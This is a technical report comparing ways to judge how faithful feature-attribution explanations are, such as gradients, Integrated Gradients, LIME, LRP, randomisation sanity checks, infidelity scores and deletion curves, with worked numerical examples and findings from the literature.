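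The plain gradient can be perfect in a different way. Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. As long as no unit switches on or off, such a network only multiplies and adds, so it is a linear function. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, write this out for a network without bias terms, the constants added at each unit. With the layers numbered 1 to L, it amounts to

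f(x) = W_L · M_(L−1) · W_(L−1) · … · M_1 · W_1 · x,

where each W is a layer's weight matrix and each M is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. The product in front of x is the gradient. Bias terms add only a constant, so for any change δ that leaves every unit in the same state,

f(x + δ) = f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ.

The network f(x1, x2) = max(0, 2·x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − 1) has two units. At (2, 3) both units are on, the output is 3 and the gradient is (2, 0). Wherever both units are on, f equals 2·x1 − 1, so a linear surrogate with the gradient as its coefficients makes no error there. If x1 falls to 1 while x2 stays at 3, the first unit switches off, and the network returns 2 while the surrogate returns 1.

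For almost any input to a ReLU network, the gradient has zero error in a small enough neighbourhood. This reflects the width of the neighbourhood and doesn't make the gradient a good explanation. For example, the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) is flat above x = 1, so the zero gradient at x = 2 reproduces f perfectly in that region but gives the only feature no credit.

### Axioms in place of a score

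If fit can't be used to judge these methods, researchers need another standard. Sundararajan and colleagues, who developed Integrated Gradients, chose axioms, which are properties that any attribution method should have. They had considered experimental tests and found problems with each. Altering the highest-ranked pixels produces images unlike any in the training data, which alone may lower the output. Checking whether the attribution falls inside a box drawn around the object penalises a method for highlighting context that the network used, such as the leaf under a cabbage butterfly. They could not think of a test that separated the faults of the attribution method from those of the model or from artefacts of altering the data.

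Completeness is one of their axioms. It implies another, sensitivity, which requires a nonzero score for a feature if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and the outputs differ. The plain gradient violates sensitivity on the flat function. LRP and DeepLIFT violate implementation invariance because their attributions can depend on a network's internal wiring as well as on the function it computes. Another axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that the function ignores, and a further one requires the attribution for a weighted sum of two networks to be the same weighted sum of their attributions.

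Sundararajan and colleagues then used a theorem from the economics of cost sharing to show that the only methods satisfying invariance, completeness and the last two axioms are those that add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, or average the results over several such paths. Integrated Gradients uses the straight line, which is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two interchangeable features with equal values.

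An axiom has an advantage over a fidelity score such as R², which has to be measured again for each new model and input. Sarpong and Commey point out that "Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness" is a theorem about the method, so it holds for every dataset. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a score. An attribution of 5 stands for 5 units of the difference between the output and the baseline output.

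Completeness can also be checked numerically. Software approximates the integral with a finite sum, so the attributions miss the exact total by a small amount. *GeoXplain* (2026), a paper on explaining weather-forecasting models, includes this check by comparing the summed attribution with the difference in the model's output. The gap is the closest thing Integrated Gradients has to a fitting error, but it shouldn't be reported in the same column as LIME's R². A finer sum can make the gap as small as the user likes, whereas more samples can't make a linear model fit a nonlinear one.

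The axioms can rule out a method, but they don't single out one correct attribution. For the function min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients returns (1, 0), because x1 is the smaller value along the whole path. The Shapley values are (½, ½). Both add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either is "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey argue further that asking which of two attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

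### How little a high score settles

Lacking a fidelity score may be less of a disadvantage than a comparison table suggests, because even a high score leaves much unknown about a surrogate. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) trained a small neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points. Burger then chose 50 inputs to which the network gave a probability between 0.49 and 0.51, fitted a logistic surrogate to 3,000 random perturbations of each input, and tested it on 4,500 new ones.

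The mean squared error was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood, but 0.1094, about twice as large, within a distance of 0.3 from the explained input. Only 4.3% of the test samples were that close, while 78.3% were at a distance of 0.7 or more, where the error was 0.0437. The overall score therefore mostly reflected the error at distant points.

Burger also computed a skill score,

skill = 1 − (surrogate's mean squared error) / (constant predictor's mean squared error),

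where the constant is the network's average output over the samples used for fitting. This is close to R², except that the constant comes from separate samples. Average skill was 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.258 near the explained input. A reader who saw only the first number would think that the surrogate described the network's behaviour around that input fairly well, when it was not much better than a constant there. Burger deliberately picked inputs on the decision boundary, where a classifier's output tends to change fastest, so the gap may be smaller for more typical inputs.

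Burger also tested the coefficients, which are what the user reads. This experiment used LIME's fitting procedure to explain a random forest's predictions for 250 records from the adult income data. Shuffling the values of every feature among the nearby samples changed the top-ranked feature in 20.4% of cases, compared with 8.0% when Burger redrew the samples. The squared error on held-out records rose only from 0.0064 to 0.0066. Two surrogates can therefore copy the model about equally well but rank different features first.

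*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) examines what a surrogate leaves out. Eshbaugh trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted one linear surrogate to its outputs over the whole dataset. The surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92. Against the true costs, R² was 0.87 for the network, 0.78 for an ordinary linear regression and only 0.67 for the surrogate. The surrogate reproduced most of the network's behaviour but missed the part that made the network better than a linear model. Some of the surrogate's shortfall is to be expected, since an ordinary regression is fitted to the true costs and the surrogate is fitted to the network's outputs.

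Eshbaugh trained the network on California house prices from the middle 80% of incomes. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 both in that group and in the top 10% of incomes. But the surrogate's root-mean-square error on the true prices was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle group and 0.086 lower in the top group. The fidelity scores didn't show that the network had become the worse predictor. These were global surrogates, so the figures don't carry over directly to LIME, but a LIME surrogate can also be faithful to a model that is wrong.

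The score can still reveal a bad fit, but these points weaken the complaint that a method without a score has not had to pass a demanding test. Burger also accepts the restriction and notes that methods that produce only attributions may need different measures of fidelity.

### Exact calculation and unfaithful maps

The main objection is that a method can compute its scores exactly and still produce an attribution that doesn't reflect the model. Guided Backpropagation is the standard example. It calculates the gradient as usual, except that it sets negative values to zero on the way back through each ReLU. It produces crisp images of the object in the picture without fitting or approximating anything.

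In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, one layer after another starting from the output, and recomputed the map at each stage. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on it should change. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels and compared the resulting maps with those of networks trained on the real labels.

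The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, failed because their maps barely changed as the weights were randomized. Their maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

With Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, the outline of a bird in one photograph remained visible in the explanations after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when the signs were included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input or by its difference from the baseline, so the picture's structure remains visible in the explanation whatever the weights are.

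In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found the same failure in several other methods with modified backward rules and explained it for one group of them. One variant of LRP passes relevance back only through positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. The product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, whose columns all point in the same direction. The relevance that reaches the input therefore has the same pattern, up to scale, regardless of the relevance assigned at the output.

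Suppose, for example, that each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron on its own side and 40% to the other. If all the relevance starts on the first neuron, the split is 0.6 to 0.4 after one layer, 0.52 to 0.48 after two, and 0.504 to 0.496 after three. If it starts on the second neuron, the split after three layers is 0.496 to 0.504. After only three layers, two opposite starting points, which could stand for "cat" and "dog", give nearly the same explanation. Checking the total would not reveal this problem, because the relevance still adds up to 1 at every layer.

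Sixt and colleagues observed this in VGG-16, a widely used image network. For a picture of a cat and a dog, the positive-only LRP rule gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel". *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) notes that attributions from the wider family of LRP rules, which includes this one, sum to f(x), apart from what biases and stabilising constants absorb. A rule can therefore satisfy this conservation requirement and still produce maps that don't reflect the layers that decide the class.

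Not every method without a surrogate fails this way. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients avoid the convergence, as does the basic LRP rule, which equals Gradient × Input in networks of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling. DeepLIFT avoids it because its positive and negative relevance can influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. The lack of a fitting step therefore doesn't predict whether a method will fail.

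### Replies to the randomisation test

Supporters of Integrated Gradients objected to how Adebayo and colleagues processed the maps. *A Note about* (2018) prints the sum of the raw scores under each map as the layers become random. This sum approximates the difference between the network's output for the image and for a black baseline, and rescaling every map to the same range removes it. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, report that Integrated Gradients passes the randomization check when the scores keep their signs.

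The choice of task also matters. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for trained models and gave visibly different maps for random ones, so both passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) agrees more closely with the original findings. The maps from all the methods that leave the gradient unmodified changed when the weights were randomized, and so did those from DeepLIFT.

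Binder and colleagues made the broadest criticism of the randomisation test. They found that Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants, which do badly on the test, clearly beat the gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients when the researchers covered parts of the image and measured how the output changed. They gave two reasons for the conflict. First, the usual similarity measure is close to its minimum for two maps of unrelated noise, so a noisy method gets a good score without being informative. Second, randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no layer above them can, so a faithful map should mark the grass as irrelevant both before and after randomisation.

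This is a convincing case against ranking methods by the test. But the second reason applies only while some layers keep their trained weights, and some maps stay similar even when every layer is randomized. To explain those maps, Zheng, Sang and Xu proved that in a wide network with one hidden layer and random weights, backward rules that filter out negative terms return approximately the input image. They interpret such a map as showing the input information that the network uses, rather than scoring each pixel's contribution. That may be useful, but it isn't an attribution in the usual sense.

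Work from 2026 confirms that the problem remains. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) re-initialised the last three layers of VGG-16 and found that the maps from one new LRP variant kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, although another similarity measure fell to around 0.5. *Playing the Network Backward* randomised whole networks and compared both the maps and the routes relevance took back through the layers. The routes changed almost completely, so the calculation had responded to the new weights. But one LRP rule's maps, which are what a user would see, partly hid this change. On a vision transformer, a type of image network, they kept a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals.

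Researchers now mostly treat the test as one check among several. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it as a measure of fidelity for feature attributions, using "fidelity" in the broad sense that this report calls faithfulness.

 

*GeoXplain* pairs the randomisation test with the completeness check and describes passing as necessary for trust but not proof of scientific validity. When the weights of its weather model were fully randomised, the maps from Integrated Gradients and RISE both became nearly constant. The test works for both methods because it compares only each method's maps from the trained and randomised models, which requires no surrogate.

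## The view that every attribution can be scored as a surrogate

An attribution is a list of numbers, and so are the coefficients of a linear model. A researcher can therefore add an intercept to the output of Integrated Gradients, treat the result as a surrogate and measure how closely it reproduces the network's outputs. Supporters of this view argue that several methods that run no regression return the same numbers as some regression would, so the surrogate exists even if nobody writes it down. They add that the infidelity score works on any attribution, including one that matches no regression.

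### Eight methods as one kind of fit

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, made the first argument. Their framework, local function approximation, defines an explanation of f at the input x as the solution of

g* = arg min over g in G of E[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)], with ξ drawn from Z.

The user chooses the class G of simple models allowed as explanations, the distribution Z of the random noise ξ, the operator (usually addition or multiplication) that combines the noise with x to produce a changed input, and the loss ℓ that measures the disagreement between f and g. The loss is valid only if its expected value is zero exactly when f and g agree at every changed input.

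Han and colleagues obtain eight existing methods from this definition. All eight use linear models for G and differ only in the other choices:

| Method | Noise | Combined with x by | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian | addition | gradient matching |
| Gradient | Gaussian, width shrinking to 0 | addition | gradient matching |
| C-LIME | Gaussian | addition | squared error |
| Integrated Gradients | uniform from 0 to 1 | multiplication | gradient matching |
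| Gradient × Input | uniform from a to 1, with a approaching 1 | multiplication | gradient matching |
| LIME | on/off, weighted by closeness | multiplication | squared error |
| KernelSHAP | on/off, Shapley weights | multiplication | squared error |
| Occlusion | on/off, one feature at a time | multiplication | squared error |

C-LIME is a version of LIME for continuous features. The gradient-matching loss is the squared distance between the gradients of f and g with respect to the noise. It compares slopes instead of outputs, so it can't determine the intercept, which Han and colleagues suggest setting to f(0).

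To check the algebra, they ran seven of the methods twice, once with Meta's Captum library and once by minimising the loss numerically. For a network with three hidden layers, the smallest distances were between the two versions of the same method.

### Why an average of gradients is a fit

A linear surrogate has the same gradient w everywhere, so under SmoothGrad's noise its expected loss is E‖∇f(x + ξ) − w‖². Let m be the mean gradient, E[∇f(x + ξ)]. Deviations from a mean average to zero, so the cross term vanishes and the loss splits into two parts:

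E‖∇f(x + ξ) − m‖² + ‖m − w‖².

Only the second part depends on w, and it is zero when w = m. SmoothGrad computes the mean m, so it returns the coefficients that minimise the loss, both for any finite set of noisy samples and in expectation. As the noise narrows, the samples approach x and m approaches the plain gradient, ∇f(x).

For Integrated Gradients, the noise multiplies the input. Let every entry of ξ equal the same random number α between 0 and 1, so that the changed inputs αx lie on the straight line from a zero baseline to x. By the chain rule, the gradient of f with respect to ξ is x ⊙ ∇f(αx), while the gradient of the surrogate w·ξ is w. The previous argument then gives

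w = x ⊙ E[∇f(αx)],

which is the formula for Integrated Gradients. If α is confined to values near 1, the average reduces to the gradient at x, and the result is Gradient × Input. In the worked example, where f = x1 + x1·x2 and x = (2, 3), the scaled gradient along the path is (2 + 6α, 6α). Its mean is (5, 3), as before.

This fit has an important weakness, because the surrogate's output on the path depends only on the sum of its coefficients. Every feature grows by the same fraction there, so the output is (w1 + w2)·α. With no intercept, surrogates with coefficients (5, 3), (8, 0) and (−100, 108) all have an R² of 0.78 for the model's outputs along the path. Only the comparison of slopes, including slopes in directions the path never takes, singles out (5, 3). The validity condition also holds in only one direction here, since two functions can agree everywhere on a line and still have different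 slopes across it. A useful fidelity score for Integrated Gradients therefore has to come from inputs off its path.

### SmoothGrad and LIME on the same noise

SmoothGrad is more closely related to regression. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) had already proved that SmoothGrad agrees in expectation with C-LIME. C-LIME draws samples from a Gaussian around x and fits an ordinary linear regression to the model's outputs, without LIME's distance weights, feature selection or binning of continuous values.

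The proof substitutes Stein's lemma into the formula for the regression coefficients. The coefficients are Σ⁻¹·cov(a, f(a)), where a is a random sample and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. Stein's lemma, a result about normal distributions, gives cov(a, f(a)) = Σ·E[∇f(a)], so the coefficients equal E[∇f(a)], the mean gradient. In the worked example, noise of (s, t) changes the output to 8 + 4s + 2t + st. The covariance of this output with s is 4 times the variance of s, and its covariance with t is 2 times the variance of t. The regression therefore returns (4, 2), the same as SmoothGrad.

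Agarwal and colleagues tested the result on small neural networks trained on simulated data and on records of company bankruptcies and online shopping sessions. The distance between the SmoothGrad and C-LIME explanations shrank as the number of samples grew. About 100 samples were enough for them to agree, far fewer than the proven bounds require. SmoothGrad converged faster than C-LIME.

So for continuous features, SmoothGrad has a natural surrogate fidelity score, which is the R² of a linear regression on the same noise. The theorem doesn't cover the on/off switches LIME uses for images and text.

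### A good fit in one neighbourhood can fail in another

Han and colleagues also use the framework to prove what they call a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case loss that any single model in G can achieve over all inputs. Suppose an explanation has a loss of at most ε throughout one neighbourhood. Then there is always another neighbourhood where its largest loss is at least d(f, G). To prove this, they find the input where the explanation's loss is largest and use the line segment from x to that input as the second neighbourhood.

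In the worked example, suppose the possible inputs fill the rectangle between (0, 0) and (2, 3), and the loss is squared error. Every linear function is off by at least 1.5 at some corner, so d(f, G) is 2.25. The tangent plane to f at (2, 3), whose slopes are the gradient, is almost perfect close to that point. But at (0, 0) it returns −6 where the model returns 0, a squared error of 36.

The theorem concerns the largest error, which may occur at a remote input that no user cares about, and it does not limit the average error. It still rules out calling any explanation "best" without stating a neighbourhood. In perturbation tests, Han and colleagues also found that different methods did best under different kinds of noise.

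### The model-recovery test

If f is linear, d(f, G) is zero and one explanation can be correct at every input. Han and colleagues use this case to check explanation methods. When f belongs to G, a method should have some noise setting for which the fit returns f.

Han and colleagues applied the test to two datasets. The World Health Organization (WHO) data contain 2,938 records of countries between 2000 and 2015, with 20 continuous features for predicting life expectancy. The HELOC data contain 9,871 applications for home-equity credit, with 24 features for predicting whether the applicant avoided falling 90 days behind on payments. They trained a linear regression on the WHO data and a logistic regression on the HELOC data, then compared the models' known weights with the explanations for 100 test records.

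SmoothGrad and the plain gradient recovered the weights. Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion returned the weights multiplied by the input. Han and colleagues trace the multiplication to the loss, in which the surrogate receives the noise ξ instead of the changed input. If the surrogate receives the changed input, Integrated Gradients becomes the average gradient along the path, without the final multiplication, and recovers the weights.

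The failure is mostly a matter of units. If a feature has weight 3 and value 2, its attribution is 6, and a reader who knows the value can recover the weight. This is impossible only when the value is 0, because the attribution is then 0 whatever the weight. The finding also exposes a tension in the framework, which requires f and g to have the same inputs. The standard forms of the five methods that failed don't meet that requirement, so on a strict reading only SmoothGrad, the gradient and C-LIME approximate f on continuous data.

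A more serious weakness of on/off noise is that it ignores how the function behaves between the on and off values. For f(x) = sin(πx) at x = 2, the output is 0 whether the feature is on or off. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion therefore all give the feature a score of 0, although the function oscillates between 1 and −1 from x = 0 to x = 2. For this reason, Han and colleagues recommend additive noise for continuous features and on/off noise for binary ones.

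Passing the test on a linear model is weak evidence about a network that is only nearly linear. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that gradients determine a linear function but become completely uninformative once the function has tiny wiggles. For example, f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x) is always within 0.01 of the line y = x, yet its slope ranges from −9 to 11.

### Methods that fall outside the framework

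Han and colleagues give three reasons in their appendix why some backpropagation methods don't minimise any valid loss. One is that the attributions of DeepLIFT, LRP and Guided Backpropagation can depend on a network's internal structure, whereas an approximation of the function f that the network computes can depend only on f.

The second reason applies to methods whose maps can be independent of the model they explain, according to earlier theoretical work. Han and colleagues put Guided Backpropagation in this group, along with Grad-CAM and FullGrad, which adds the contributions of a network's bias terms to the input gradient. The claim seems too strong for Grad-CAM in practice, since its maps changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights.

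Finally, methods that report absolute values can't recover a negative weight, so their loss can't be valid. Grad-CAM would have the same problem because its final map has no negative values.

A method outside the framework doesn't produce a best fit, but its scores can still be used as coefficients in the additive formula that Sarpong and Commey apply to DeepLIFT and LRP. The formula starts from the baseline output, and the error of the resulting function can be measured.

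### Infidelity is the error of a surrogate forced through f(x)

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced infidelity as a score that needs no fitting step. In symbols, an attribution φ predicts that subtracting a random change I from x will lower the output by φ·I, and the mean squared error of that prediction is

INFD(φ) = E[(φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

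To see the surrogate in this formula, take the linear function that equals f(x) at x and has slopes φ:

g(u) = f(x) + φ·(u − x).

At the changed input u = x − I, it returns f(x) − φ·I. The model's output minus the surrogate's is then

f(x − I) − g(x − I) = φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)).

Infidelity averages the square of this quantity, so it is the mean squared error of a linear surrogate whose intercept is set so that the surrogate matches the model at x. Converted to an R², it can fill the blank cell for Integrated Gradients.

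The formula treats φ as slopes. The plain gradient is already a slope, but Integrated Gradients and occlusion return amounts of output, which must be divided by the difference between the input and the baseline. Yeh and colleagues call the slopes local attributions and the amounts global ones, and advise comparing the two kinds separately.

Because infidelity is a squared error, least squares gives the attribution that minimises it:

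φ* = (E[I·Iᵀ])⁻¹ · E[I·(f(x) − f(x − I))].

Yeh and colleagues show that several familiar methods minimize infidelity for some choice of the perturbation I, after conversion to the right units. Tiny changes to one feature at a time give the gradient in the limit. Removing one whole feature at a time gives occlusion, and removing random subsets of features with KernelSHAP's weights gives the Shapley values. If the only perturbation replaces the whole input with the baseline, every attribution that satisfies completeness has an infidelity of zero.

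### Scores for the worked example

The model outputs 8 at x = (2, 3). Removing x1 lowers the output by 8, removing x2 lowers it by 6, and removing both lowers it by 8. Integrated Gradients predicts falls of 5, 3 and 8, so its squared errors are 9, 9 and 0. The gradient (4, 2) predicts falls of 4 × 2 = 8, 2 × 3 = 6 and 8 + 6 = 14, so its squared errors are 0, 0 and 36.

The table gives these results and the R² on the four on/off inputs and on inputs with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to each feature. All the surrogates pass through f(x). The last row is the attribution that minimises infidelity over the three removals.

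| Attribution, in units of output | R², four on/off inputs | R², Gaussian noise | Infidelity, three removals | Infidelity, single removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, as slopes times input (8, 6) | 0.16 | 0.9995 | 12 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients (5, 3) | 0.58 | 0.84 | 6 | 9 |
| Least-squares optimum (6, 4) | 0.72 | 0.93 | 4 | 4 |

For scale, an attribution of (0, 0) has an infidelity of 54.7 over the three removals.

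Whether the gradient or Integrated Gradients ranks higher depends on the test. Integrated Gradients does better when both features can be removed together, because it counts the shared 6 only once, while the gradient counts it twice and overshoots by 6. The gradient scores perfectly on single removals only for functions like this one, which have no curved response to either feature alone. For f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which is flat at x = 2, Integrated Gradients predicts the effect of removal from that point exactly and the gradient misses it.

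Under Gaussian noise, the output is 8 + 4s + 2t + st, and the tangent plane misses only the product st. Its mean squared error is 0.0001, against an output variance of 0.2001. To score Integrated Gradients, we divide its attributions, 5 and 3, by the inputs, 2 and 3, to get slopes of 2.5 and 1. The mean squared error is then 0.0326, which gives the R² of 0.84. If someone forgets to divide, R² rises to 0.90. The increase is a coincidence of these numbers, but it shows that the score can't be used to detect a mistake with units.

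The score also depends on the intercept. The equally weighted LIME fit had the same coefficients, (5, 3), but scored 0.79 because LIME also fitted the intercept. A researcher who fills the blank cell this way therefore has to force LIME's surrogate through f(x) too, which lowers its score to 0.58.

For attributions without completeness, the score also depends on which point the surrogate passes through. Gradient × Input has an R² of 0.16 if the surrogate starts at f(x) and subtracts attributions. If it starts at the baseline output and adds them, as in Sarpong and Commey's formula, it predicts 14 for the full input and R² falls to −1.5.

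### What infidelity found on real images

Yeh and colleagues scored backpropagation methods and KernelSHAP together on three image datasets. They changed the images by removing square patches, and the explanations included multiplication by the image minus the baseline. "Square" is the attribution optimised for this test. Lower scores are better.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
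| Gradient | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.89 | 13.94 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.15 |
| KernelSHAP | 1.20 | 5.78 | – |
| Square | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

So one column can list methods with and without a surrogate, though Square gets the best score by construction. The values are in squared units of the model's output, so 16 on CIFAR-10 and 0.25 on ImageNet can't be compared.

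On ImageNet, Guided Backpropagation had the lowest infidelity of the four backpropagation methods, but its maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights. Lower infidelity than other methods therefore doesn't show that a method's maps depend on what the network has learned.

Yeh and colleagues also tested whether infidelity tracks what people can learn from an explanation. They trained one model to classify birds and frogs from a picture and another to classify them from the caption beside it. Sixteen people then looked at explanations and guessed which half of the image each model used.

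| Explanation | Infidelity | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Optimised for infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

The order is the same in both columns, but this is weak evidence. Each participant saw each kind of explanation once per model, so each row has only 32 guesses, and the first three rows differ by about one guess each. Yeh and colleagues optimised the last explanation for removing the left or right half of the image, and the question participants answered was also about halves.

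### Versions from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use infidelity to evaluate gradient-based methods. *FRInGe* (2026), which presents a variant of Integrated Gradients, estimates it from 50 Gaussian perturbations per image with a standard deviation of 0.02. But Yeh and colleagues had asked for "significant perturbations". With noise this small, the score mainly measures how well an attribution matches the slope at x, which favours the plain gradient wherever the network is smooth.

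Other methods optimise the score directly. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) combines several attributions and chooses their weights to improve measures such as infidelity. The combination's low infidelity then comes partly from fitting the weights, much like a surrogate's R² on the samples used to fit it.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, apply the surrogate view to language models. They remove random parts of a prompt and record the probability that the model still generates the same text. For each removal, they treat the sum of the remaining parts' scores as a linear surrogate's prediction. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities. Ranks don't depend on the intercept or the overall scale, which avoids two of the problems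 above, but they discard information. In the worked example, the gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all put the four on/off inputs in the same order, so they all score 0.95.

*LAMP* (2025), a paper on fitting local linear surrogates to language models, regresses the class probabilities of two Qwen3 models on features from Integrated Gradients and compares the R² with that of its own surrogates. The surrogate based on Integrated Gradients worked better on rewritten text. However, the regression fits new coefficients, so its R² measures how useful the features are for prediction and doesn't test the original attribution. Bodria and colleagues had the same problem in their survey when they trained an extra classifier on SHAP values.

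*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) treats smoothed explanations as exact gradients of an implicit surrogate. Its "explanation gap" is the squared difference between the surrogate's gradient and the model's, integrated over the training data. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition. The surrogate is usually inaccessible, so in practice the paper compares the amount of fine detail in a method's map with the amount in the plain gradient map.

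On a ReLU network trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, the differences, multiplied by 10,000, were 0.104 for SmoothGrad, 0.097 for Grad-CAM, 0.090 for Guided Backpropagation, 0.007 for Integrated Gradients, and 0.005 for both DeepLIFT and LRP. The measure can therefore score several methods outside Han and colleagues' framework, but it ignores position. Mehrpanah and colleagues count its insensitivity to shifts as an advantage, but a map could highlight the wrong part of the image and score as well as before. The measure also counts any departure from the plain gradient's level of detail as a loss, which is justified only if the gradient is correct.

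The framework has spread beyond input features. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes it in a wider account that also covers attributing a model's behaviour to its training data and internal components.

### The objection that a method never claimed to be a surrogate

Critics can reply that all these scores test a prediction that isn't part of the method. Integrated Gradients guarantees that the attributions 5 and 3 add up to the difference of 8 from the baseline, but not that removing x1 alone will lower the output by 5. The gradient describes how the output responds to an infinitesimal change at x, not to the removal of a whole feature. On this account, an R² of 0.58 or 0.16 shows that an extrapolation the researcher added to the method failed.

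*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives mathematical support for keeping the two kinds of claim apart. It covers methods that satisfy completeness and a form of linearity, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. It proves that, for model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, these methods' attributions can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves near x. A one-feature case shows why. At x = 2 with baseline 0, the flat function above and the function x/2 both rise by 1 in total, so completeness gives each an attribution of 1, even though the first is constant near x = 2 and the second is rising. The gradient distinguishes them, since it is 0 for the first and ½ for the second.

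The reply is that people do read attributions as predictions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers interpreted Shapley values near zero as meaning that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's estimate of patient survival. That is a claim about what happens when the rule is removed, so a removal test can show it to be wrong. The axioms behind Shapley values don't guarantee that such a conclusion is correct.

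*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) generalises this reply by rewriting existing faithfulness tests, including infidelity, as comparisons between the model's behaviour and a claim that the test assigns to the explanation. It also proves that infidelity can rank two explanations in the opposite order from tests that delete the top features or keep only those features. The attribution itself doesn't specify any of these claims, so an evaluator has to justify choosing one by how people will use the explanation.

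Their case study is the notice a US lender must send after refusing credit, which has to list the principal reasons for the decision. The law and the form of the notice support some of the choices in a bank's proposed procedure for selecting those reasons, but leave others open. A setting can therefore narrow the choice of which claim to test, but it doesn't always determine that choice.

This reply justifies scoring Integrated Gradients as a surrogate when people will use the attribution to predict the effects of particular changes. The score then measures how well the attribution predicts those effects, provided the test uses the same changes. It still isn't a fitting error like LIME's, because Integrated Gradients isn't computed by minimising it. If predicting those effects is the only goal, fitting a surrogate directly is the better choice under the framework. In the worked example, the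 least-squares surrogate, (6, 4), had a lower error over the three removals than either backpropagation attribution.

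## The view that all methods should be tested by changing the input

Anyone who shows a user the attribution (5, 3) implies that x1 matters more than x2, even if the method doesn't predict the exact effect of removing either. Researchers can check this weaker claim by removing features in the order of their scores and watching how the output changes. This test requires only an attribution and the ability to run the model, so it works for LIME, occlusion, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and TreeSHAP. On this view, a comparison of methods from different families should report such tests for every method and leave out surrogate fidelity.

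The eight tests that Shanklin and colleagues rewrote in a common form use only the model's scores for the original input and for changed inputs. Some, including infidelity, check whether the attributions match how much the output changes. Others check whether changing the top features lowers the score, or whether the top features alone keep it high.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion and insertion scores in the same paper as RISE. Deletion starts from the original image, sets the map's highest-scoring pixels to zero, records the probability of the predicted class, and repeats this with the next batch until the whole image is black. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. If the highest-scoring pixels are the ones the model relies on, the probability falls early and the area is small. Insertion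 starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, highest-scoring first, so a large area is better.

In the worked example, deleting x1 first takes the output from 8 to 0, where it stays when x2 is deleted. The curve has two segments, each half a unit wide, and the area under each is its width times the average of its two ends. The total area is therefore ½ × (8 + 0)/2 + ½ × (0 + 0)/2 = 2. Deleting x2 first takes the output from 8 to 2 to 0, for an area of 2.5 + 0.5 = 3. A smaller area is better for deletion, so the ranking with x1 on top correctly gets the better score. It also gets the better score for insertion, where a larger area is better: the area is 3 if x1 is inserted first and 2 if x2 is.

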